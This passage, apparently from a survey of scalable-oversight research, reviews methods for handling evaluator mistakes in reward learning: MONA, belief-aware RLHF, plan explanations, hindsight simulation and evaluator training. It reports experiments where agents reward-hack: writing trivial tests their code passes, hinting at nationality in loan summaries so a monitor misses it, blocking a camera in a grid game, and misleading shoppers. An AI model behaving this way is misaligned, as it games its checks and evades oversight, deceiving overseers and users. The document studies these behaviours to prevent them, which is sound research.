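Suppose the first step of an exploit has a reward of −0.1 and lets the agent collect an extra 1 later. Ordinary training credits that step with 0.9. Under MONA, an evaluator who sees no use in the step gives it no approval, so its total is −0.1 and the agent learns not to take it, even if the evaluator doesn't recognise the exploit. The first step of an excellent plan would also get −0.1 if it had the same immediate reward and the evaluator saw no use in it.

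MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The agent can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is, so the evaluator may wrongly approve an action at any step.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each main comparison, both methods used the same rewards but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

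In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they were too easy. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones.

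The second environment involved loan applications. A model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the data the researchers built, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA averaged about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher because the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. A monitor for mentions of nationality almost never penalised either model.

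The third was a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's published data, that the ordinary agent used this exploit in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

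### What MONA gives up

In all three environments, the reward lost by using MONA came from exploits, so losing it was an improvement. None of the environments contained a good plan that the evaluator couldn't follow. The experiments therefore show the benefit of withholding approval but don't measure its main cost, which is losing such plans. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this cost, writing that move 37 "would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA".

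The limit is less strict than it may sound, because the evaluator only has to recognise a useful action, not think of it first. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval reflects perfect play, the agent's policy does too. But the misinformed evaluator at the cliff would still prefer the detour, so an agent trained on its approval would take it. MONA protects against exploits by relying more on the evaluator's foresight, so the agent also learns any mistakes in that foresight.

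The approval in the original grid experiment came from a calculation based on the intended behaviour, which real evaluators couldn't supply. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. One model predicted how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another did the same for the exploit, and the difference between the two predictions served as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

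This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit the reward. The original experiment is a little more encouraging about imperfect approval. When Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of noise to the approval, they still got good performance without exploits by letting the agent look a few steps ahead.

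### Options between approving and rejecting

If evaluators reject every action they don't understand, agents can do only what evaluators already understand. Shah and colleagues describe the same trade-off for exploration, since an agent that explores less finds fewer exploits but also fewer creative solutions. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, which could do only limited damage, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. Their argument applies mainly to the first row of the threshold table, where a bad action does lasting damage.

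Evaluators can also abstain. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, they could decline to compare two clips, which kept guesses out of the training data. This works only if the developer records abstentions separately. The 2024 study instead counted "unsure" as disapproval. Even with separate records, the reward model must still score the opaque action, and it will do so by extrapolating from more familiar ones.

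A sandbox trial, in which the agent tries the action where it can do no real damage, may be worth much more. Suppose an action is 80% likely to be good, with the original gain of 4 and loss of 100. The expected return is −16.8 from approving it outright and 0 from rejecting it. If a trial reduces the return by 1 and always reveals whether the action is good, running the trial first has an expected return of 2.2. That falls to 0.2 if the trial misses one bad action in ten, and to −1.8 if it misses one in five. When the possible loss is this large, relying on a sandbox that leaves out an important part of the real environment can be worse than rejecting the action without a trial.

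Evaluators can also wait for the real outcome, which would have settled many doubts about move 37. Waiting suits actions whose possible harm is small or reversible. For actions that are both important and irreversible, Shah and colleagues suggest that the agent check with the user first, although that helps only if the user can judge the answer.

Trials and delayed judgements become riskier when their results feed back into training. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model used each summary to make the loan decision. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints improved the outcome. A developer can reduce this problem by using a trial only to decide whether an action may go ahead, not as a reward. But choosing the best of thousands of candidates by their trial results would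 again favour any that exploit the trial.

Developers can also choose how far ahead the agent looks. It can count the rewards from the next few steps, rather than only the immediate reward, and rely on the evaluator's approval for everything after that. In the grid, looking further ahead generally improved performance until the agent started blocking the camera. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. Developers won't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit needs, so Farquhar and colleagues advise them to make a conservative estimate.

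## Learning the reward while allowing for the evaluator's beliefs

MONA and approval thresholds do not correct the evaluator's mistakes. Another approach is to correct for them while learning the reward. It treats a rating as evidence about both what the evaluator wants and what they believe, and aims to infer what they want by allowing for their beliefs.

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can't grip hardwood and may get stuck on it. The robot cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor, and a user who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. An algorithm that assumes the user does know will infer that they want the robot to enter the living room even if it gets stuck, whereas one that allows for the user's ignorance can infer that they just want clean floors.

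### Fear of falling or dislike of edges?

The misinformed evaluator at the cliff values the edge path at −2.8 because they think it carries a 10% chance of a fall. Another evaluator might know that the ground is firm but dislike seeing the agent near an edge so much that they subtract 10.8 from the path's return of 8, which also gives −2.8. We therefore cannot distinguish the two evaluators by how they compare the edge path with the detour, however many comparisons we collect. Yet the agent should take the edge path for the first evaluator and the detour for the second.

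A different comparison might distinguish the two evaluators. Suppose a net below the cliff reduces the penalty for a fall from 100 to 1. The fearful evaluator now values the edge path at 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 1 = 7.1 and prefers it, while the other still values it at −2.8. But this test assumes that the net changes nothing the second evaluator cares about, and someone who dislikes the sight of a sheer drop might not mind one with a net.

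In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that an algorithm can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how they choose. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward into choices. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. An evaluator who picks a detour may want exactly what they choose, want the opposite of everything they choose, or want nothing and choose out of habit. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the algorithm knows what the person would do in every situation.

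Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any reasonable programming language, the three odd explanations above are about as short as an explanation can be. They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of someone's wants and biases would be longer, since it has to specify when and how strongly each bias applies. An algorithm therefore needs assumptions about people's wants or reasoning that it can't get from watching them. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree, so the requirement isn't hopeless.

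Marklund and Van Roy assume that false beliefs affect only V, the evaluator's estimate of the reward after a clip ends. This works for a clip that stops halfway along the cliff, because a fearful evaluator's V is low there. But if the evaluator compares two planned routes that both end at the goal, V cancels out, and the method would wrongly attribute the effect of the fear to a dislike of edges.

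### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Gong and Zhang assume a particular link between beliefs and ratings. The evaluator imagines the best policy for the robot, given what they want and how they think its actions work, and rates the robot by how closely it follows that policy. The predicted rating is

highest possible rating × (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

where π₁ to πₙ are the probabilities that the imagined policy gives to the robot's n actions. If the highest rating is 10 and the robot takes two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 10 × √0.36 = 6.

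The GeReL method starts with a rough probability distribution over reward functions and another over the dynamics the evaluator might believe in. It draws samples from both, works out the policy and ratings that each sample implies, and shifts the distributions towards the samples that best predict the real ratings. It repeats this until the distributions settle.

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a 7 by 7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One simulated evaluator believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped, and another was wrong about all four directions. The table shows how far the learned rewards were from the true ones, so lower values are better.

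| Method | Evaluator's beliefs | Up and down swapped | All four directions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Learned | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| An earlier joint method, adapted to ratings | Learned | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| GeReL without belief learning | Assumed correct | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Assumed correct | 23.3 | 28.0 |

With up and down swapped, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of what the evaluator wanted. The test favoured GeReL, though, because the simulated evaluators based their ratings on their rewards and beliefs in much the way GeReL assumes.

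The researchers then tested the method with people. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain, and could use an umbrella to stay dry at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, and both saw the same seven demonstrations. After exclusions, each group had 12 people.

Before the demonstrations, people rated the humanoid as more likely than the wheeled robot to spill coffee while holding an umbrella (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although in the researchers' set-up it was less likely to. People also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83), which is a preference rather than a mistaken belief. From the ratings alone, GeReL recovered the direction of both differences. The version that assumed correct beliefs estimated that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

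This evidence is encouraging but weak. Guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time, and the researchers did not independently measure how much each person cared about a wet robot compared with spilled coffee.

Gong and Zhang reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that the impossibility result applies when the planner is unknown. GeReL fixes the planner and leaves only the reward and the believed dynamics to be learned. This rules out an evaluator who always chooses the opposite of what they want, but it doesn't distinguish the two evaluators at the cliff, who use the same planner and give the same answers. Gong and Zhang accept that several combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings, and that the starting distributions then help decide which one GeReL finds. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) attempted the harder task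 of learning the planner too. It concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

### What known beliefs can and can't settle

Suppose the algorithm knows that the evaluator at the cliff expects a 10% chance of a fall. It still has to work out the value of a safe crossing, x, and of a fall, y. If the detour is worth 4, the evaluator's comparisons show only that

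0.9 × x + 0.1 × y = −2.8

The true values, x = 8 and y = −100, satisfy this equation, but so do x = −2 and y = −10. With the second pair, a safe crossing is worth less than the detour, so the agent would still avoid the edge. If the evaluator also compares the detour with a run in which they see the agent fall, the algorithm can learn that y is −100, and x must then be 8.

Lang and colleagues prove the general version of this. The evaluator's answers depend only on apparent returns (how good each behaviour looks to them), so comparisons can't reveal a change to the return function that leaves every apparent return the same. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes that some reward function could produce. If it contains only zero, unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant. Otherwise, the algorithm may learn a return function that fits every answer but leads to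 bad behaviour.

In the silent NumPy installation example, the evaluator's judgements of all the logs together leave no ambiguity about the returns. The distrustful evaluator, who gives a quiet success a 10% chance, values an empty log at 0.5. That value alone fits the true returns of 5 for a quiet success and 0 for skipping the installation, but it also fits 14 and −1. The other logs rule out such alternatives because returns are sums of rewards for the situations an agent passes through. Any reward function that changed these two returns but kept the empty log at 0.5 would change the apparent return of some other log.

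In the CUDA example, the reward function remains partly ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's answers determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors would fit those answers as well as the correct one.

Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's beliefs into the training of the reward model and compared the result with standard RLHF in four simulated cases.

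| Task | Evaluator's belief about a log that doesn't mention the package | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, which installs half the time | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, which installs 10% of the time | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Attempts it openly | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy | 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips it | Installs quietly (best) |
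| NumPy | 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs with verbose output | Installs quietly (best) |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the second CUDA result to luck, because the feedback didn't determine the return function in either CUDA case. The theory predicts both NumPy results. All four cases used the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, so they show what is possible with perfect information about the evaluator.

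Even a successful correction doesn't change the evaluator's beliefs, so the distrustful evaluator would keep marking down the quiet installation. Correcting for beliefs can also backfire when ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which a return function that fits the evaluator's answers leads to a worse policy than ignoring the beliefs would.

### Modelling beliefs about features

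Lang and colleagues' method requires the probability that the evaluator gives to every possible course of events after seeing each log. Nobody could write these down for a realistic task, and people don't think that way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Forré, uses features instead, such as whether a program has a security hole. A designer has to specify:

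- which features matter to the evaluator
- how strongly each feature is present in each behaviour
- how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, given what they see
- any known limits on how the evaluator could value the features.

The algorithm can then infer from the ratings how much the evaluator likes each feature. Suppose a reviewer gives a sound program a 5 and a similar program a −3 because they notice a security hole, so the hole has a weight of −8. If the reviewer overlooks a hole in another program and gives it a 5, an algorithm that accounts for the oversight can score the program −3. If the reviewer wrongly suspects a hole in an unusual but sound program and gives it a −3, the algorithm can likewise correct the false rejection by scoring the program 5.

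This fails if the reviewer never notices a hole in any program they see. The ratings then contain no information about how bad holes are, and the algorithm could even infer that they are good. Lang and Forré prove that the problem disappears if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes are present in the examples. Evaluators can therefore misread many examples, as long as they sometimes recognise each feature that matters. Even this condition may fail for an unfamiliar strategy, whose main strength may be something the evaluator has never recognised.

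The designer is also unlikely to know the evaluator's exact features. Lang and Forré show that the designer can instead use a broader model if it covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model allows. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity about the returns, it leads to the correct ones.

But a broader model may leave more ambiguity. In one example, a hand has to press a button on a 2 by 2 grid, and the evaluator watches from below, so can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the model allows any reward for pressing, an algorithm could raise the reward for one scene, lower it for the mirror image, and still match all the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the designer assumes that scenes differing only by a rotation or reflection are equally good.

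For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activations of a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). One version of the model would represent the behaviour as it is, and a second would represent it as the evaluator sees it. The second version could be prompted to imitate a typical evaluator's thinking or saved from an earlier stage of training. The developer would use the second version's activations to find weights that predict the evaluator's ratings, then apply those weights to the first version's activations.

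Lang and Forré have not tested this proposal, and they think its weakest assumption is that the second version would share the evaluator's beliefs. An earlier version of a model might well miss the same security hole as human reviewers. There is less reason to expect it to share their unfounded fears, which it would have to do to correct false rejections.

### When the belief model is wrong

In the cliff example, suppose the algorithm knows that a fall is worth −100 but has to guess the evaluator's estimate of the risk. The evaluator's actual estimate is 10%. If the algorithm guesses 9%, it infers that a safe crossing is worth 6.8 instead of the correct 8, and if it guesses 11%, it infers 9.2. The agent still takes the edge path for any guess above about 6.5%. Below that, the algorithm allows too little for the evaluator's fear, and the agent takes the detour.

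Allowing for a fear that the evaluator doesn't have can cause the opposite error, turning a correct rejection into the equivalent of a false approval. Suppose an evaluator knows that the ground is firm but values the edge path at only 2 because its sharp stones damage the robot. An algorithm that assumes this evaluator expects a 10% chance of a fall infers that a safe crossing is worth 13.3. The agent then takes the edge path instead of the better detour, because the algorithm has mistaken a sound objection for a false belief.

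Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return function, provided that the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity. For small enough errors in the beliefs, the bound on the error in the return function is proportional to the error in the beliefs. The bound also depends on how clearly the evaluator's beliefs distinguish one return function from another, so it can be very loose when two quite different return functions would produce nearly the same answers.

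Hong and colleagues studied how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the rewards inferred from a person's demonstrations of a task. They first showed that when actions vary continuously, a person's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

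Their second result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most a constant times the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, but in grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. This was true for simulated biases and for one the researchers derived from real people's demonstrations.

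These results are a good reason to refine a belief model that is already nearly right, but they are little reassurance to a developer who ignores beliefs altogether, because the resulting error can be very large. The standard comparison formula predicts that the misinformed evaluator will choose the edge path 88% of the time, but the actual figure is 3%.

Developers could improve a belief model by asking evaluators what they believe as well as what they prefer, but the answers would have to be fairly precise. Shaheen and colleagues' five-point question about slipping probably couldn't distinguish an evaluator who expects a 5% chance of a fall from one who expects 10%, and that difference determines which path the agent takes at the cliff.

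## Explaining actions and showing their outcomes

Developers can try to change what an evaluator knows instead of correcting for the evaluator's false beliefs. They can explain the action, show its outcome, train the evaluator, or teach the ideas behind the agent's choices. Any of these could make the evaluator accept more correct actions, but also more wrong ones, so a fair test has to count both.

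### The smallest set of facts that justifies a plan

Model reconciliation explains an agent's plan by correcting the observer's model of what actions do and cost. It applies when the plan is the best one in the agent's model but not in the observer's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* defines an explanation as a set of changes to the observer's model that makes the plan best there too. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) call the smallest such set a minimally complete explanation.

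Suppose the evaluator at the cliff is wrong about three things. They think the edge carries a 10% chance of a fall. They don't know that a bridge on the detour has collapsed, so they value the detour at 9 instead of 4. They also think the flag at the goal is red, when it is blue.

| What the agent tells the evaluator | Edge path | Detour | Route that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.8 | 9 | Detour |
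| The edge is firm | 8 | 9 | Detour |
| The bridge is down | −2.8 | 4 | Detour |
| Both facts | 8 | 4 | Edge path |

The minimally complete explanation is the pair of facts about the edge and the bridge. It leaves out the flag, which makes no difference. A program can find this explanation by trying single facts, then pairs, and recomputing the best route each time. An explanation limited to facts about the chosen route would mention only the firm ground. The evaluator would then accept that the edge path works but still think the detour was better.

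Chakraborti and colleagues tested such explanations in a game based on search and rescue. The 27 players saw an outdated map and a robot's route, and had to say whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation, which marked changes on their map. Players who asked for one usually answered correctly.

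The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 facts to explain. Routes that already looked best on the outdated map needed no explanation but had an average cost of 16. A robot that avoids explaining itself by doing what people expect can therefore end up with routes that have almost three times the cost. Players still asked for an explanation of the expected routes about a third of the time.

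The game provides little evidence about false approvals, because the researchers warned players that approving an impossible route would lose them 400 points but never showed them one. On several maps, a partial explanation didn't prove that the best route was best, so the researchers counted "merely workable" as correct even though it was wrong about the route. The game therefore measured whether people drew the right conclusion from the facts they saw.

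The bigger weakness is that the method assumes the robot's own model is correct, as *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) points out. If the edge is slippery but the robot models it as firm, the method will still select "the edge is firm". An evaluator who believes this will wrongly approve behaviour they would otherwise have been right to reject.

The agent also needs to know what the evaluator believes. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) uses a dialogue instead of this knowledge. The person objects that the plan wouldn't work, or proposes one they think is better, and the robot adds facts that answer the objection. The robot still needs a model that it can break into separate facts, and a policy learned by trial and error may not have one.

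### Seeing the outcome before giving a rating

Evaluators can also correct their beliefs by watching the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues note that someone who sees a robot drive through a corridor they thought was blocked can work out that it is clear.

But a cautious evaluator may stop the agent before seeing any outcome. The evaluator at the cliff would need to see about 44 safe crossings to be fairly sure that the risk isn't 10%. If they stop nine runs in ten at the edge, the agent needs about 440 attempts to complete 44 crossings.

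A simulated outcome avoids both the wait and the danger. The method in *RLHS*, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has three steps:

1. A user consults the agent and makes a decision.
2. A world model, which is a program that predicts what happens next, simulates the result of that decision.
3. The evaluator sees this result and only then gives feedback.

The main test used shopping chatbots that had more information about the products than the customers did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. During training, a large language model served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. Afterwards, 200 people shopped with the trained chatbots, and buyers learned whether their purchase had the required feature.

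| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

When people rated the two chatbots immediately, they scored them almost equally, although one often led them to buy the wrong thing. Rating in hindsight removed these false approvals. The experiment didn't include good advice that looked bad, so it doesn't show how well hindsight prevents false rejections. The training also used no human feedback, but in a separate check, the language model's choice between two shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

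### How accurate the simulator has to be

The argument for simulated hindsight holds even if the simulator makes mistakes. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback gets better ratings by making the customer too optimistic. It can't influence a simulator that never sees the conversation, so exaggerating no longer improves its ratings.

*RLHS* tested this by replacing the large world model with the small chatbot's own model. The true score was 0.12 with the small model, 0.18 with the large one and −0.71 with immediate feedback. A rough simulator was therefore good enough, but it only had to get simple facts right, such as whether a television had a certain resolution.

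Predicting whether an unfamiliar strategy will work is much harder. At the cliff, a simulator that put the risk of a fall above 1 in 27 would make the edge path look worse than the detour on average, reproducing the evaluator's false belief. If the agent was clumsy but the simulator always showed it crossing safely, the evaluator would approve a dangerous route.

Even an accurate simulator can mislead if the evaluator sees only one outcome per comparison. Suppose the agent falls on 10% of its edge-path crossings, so the detour is better. In nine comparisons out of ten, the evaluator sees a safe crossing and, with β = 0.5, prefers the edge path 88% of the time. In the tenth, they see a fall and almost never prefer it. The edge path wins 79% of comparisons overall, so a reward model that is given the routes but not the outcomes will rank it first. Showing ten simulated crossings at once would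 let the evaluator weigh one fall against nine safe arrivals.

### Training evaluators and rewording the question

Evaluators may also compare clips differently from how the learning algorithm assumes. Researchers usually respond by changing the algorithm's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people compare clips, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

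The researchers taught all participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game like the one in the earlier van study. They steered some groups towards judging clips by partial return (the reward within the clip) and others by regret (the loss compared with the best play). In a version of the game where chance affected the outcome, they steered one group towards change in expected return, which also counts good and bad luck.

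| Intervention | Target | Did answers move towards the target? | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score | Partial return | Yes | Better |
| Showing each clip's score | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | Worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Better |
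| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | Slightly | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Better |
| Rewording, in a game of chance | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Better |
| Rewording, in a game of chance | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

The experiment that showed people the scores had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests in those smaller experiments compared individual answers, which came from so few people that the results are probably less certain than they look.

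Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training in regret failed to carry over because calculating it and then learning a new game tired people out. Untrained people's answers were already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording the question is the easiest intervention. Changing the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. In the game of chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people count luck, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret, which does not include luck. Developers should therefore test a new wording before they rely on it.

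These interventions could prevent some misjudgements. For instance, an evaluator who has learned to judge decisions is less likely to mark down a good bet because it lost. But the evaluator who thinks the cliff edge is slippery would still judge the detour to be the better decision. If they saw a safe crossing and had to judge only immediate outcomes, they would prefer the edge path, but they would also approve a reckless agent's lucky crossing.

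### Where teaching becomes steering

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing what those people want. This distinction is easy to keep in a game where the researchers decide what each outcome is worth, but harder in real tasks, where developers collect ratings because they don't already know that.

An evaluator may know that the ground is firm but still dislike seeing the agent near an edge. Telling them again that the ground is firm does no harm, and they can still object. Training them to score the edge path at 8 would remove their objection from the data, and the reward model would then learn the developer's opinion from the evaluator's answers.

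Showing evaluators each clip's score goes furthest in this direction, because calculating the score requires the reward function that the ratings are meant to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this method only as a proof of concept. Developers who train evaluators could keep a second, untrained group and examine the cases where the groups disagree. Some disagreements will reflect mistakes that the training corrected, and others preferences that it suppressed.

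### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Learning an idea can help an evaluator recognise good actions in many situations, whereas a fact about one cliff helps with only one decision. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and tested whether chess grandmasters could learn them.

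For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at each step, where z is the network's internal activity and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. (For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the solutions, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most weights to zero. Each solution is a candidate concept.

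The researchers kept only the concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe them better than patterns from human games did.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that regrouping is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

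Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

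Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, since these players had little left to learn from ordinary teaching. But only four players took part, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may have learned only to look for counterintuitive moves.

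That last possibility matters a lot for evaluators, because a player who had only become more willing to play strange moves would have improved on this test while getting worse at rejecting bad ones. The study counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer and included no puzzles in which a strange move was a blunder. Adding such puzzles would show whether the players had learned the concepts or had only learned to trust AlphaZero.

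### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

An explanation can't help an evaluator much if it leaves them unsure what the agent is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people situations from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

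| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video worked best, perhaps because it showed what the agent went on to do. Even so, people who had seen a video mistook the agent that was trying to die for one trying to survive in 21 of 100 answers. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although their answers after reading it were close to chance. Evaluators' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

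Combining explanations may work better than giving one alone. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people on a simple strategy game. Participants understood the agent significantly better only when they saw both a map of its attention and bars showing its expected rewards.

### Accepting good advice and bad advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors directly. The study asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Overall, people rejected about 28% of the correct advice, so there was ample room to reduce false rejections.

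| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The rise in accepting wrong advice could easily be due to chance, but so could the difference between that rise and the rise in accepting right advice. The study therefore gives no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People made more correct decisions mainly because they followed the AI more often, and it was usually right.

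At these percentages, people given explanations would accept about 35 more correct pieces of advice and six more wrong ones out of every 1,000. If rejecting correct advice is as bad as accepting wrong advice, explanations help. But if accepting a correct action gains 4 and accepting a wrong one loses 100, as with the permanent damage considered earlier, explanations gain about 140 and lose about 600.

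In another part of the experiment, more detail made people trust the AI more. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and acceptance of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. People treated agreement between these two conclusions as a sign that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

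People have some ability to tell good advice from bad. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants switched to the AI's answer in about half of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in a third of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving users a supporting explanation without an opposing one only when their trust is low. This might keep users from rejecting correct advice without raising the trust of those who already trust the AI too much, but it requires measuring trust accurately.

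Experts may be better at resisting bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult cases. Always following the advice would have led to what the study defined as the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw plain recommendations chose that treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw less prescriptive advice.

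But most of the advice in these cases was poor, so a physician who distrusted it would have done well. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a harder situation, the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which doctors must distinguish unusual recommendations that are better than normal practice from ones that would harm the patient. A test of that ability would need both kinds of recommendation and a reliable way to tell them apart.

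## Breaking judgements into parts and debating them

Even with a good explanation, the evaluator still has to judge the whole action. When the action is too complex for that, developers can have the evaluator judge its parts and combine the results, or have two AI systems argue about it until they reach a point that the evaluator can settle.

### Recursive reward modelling

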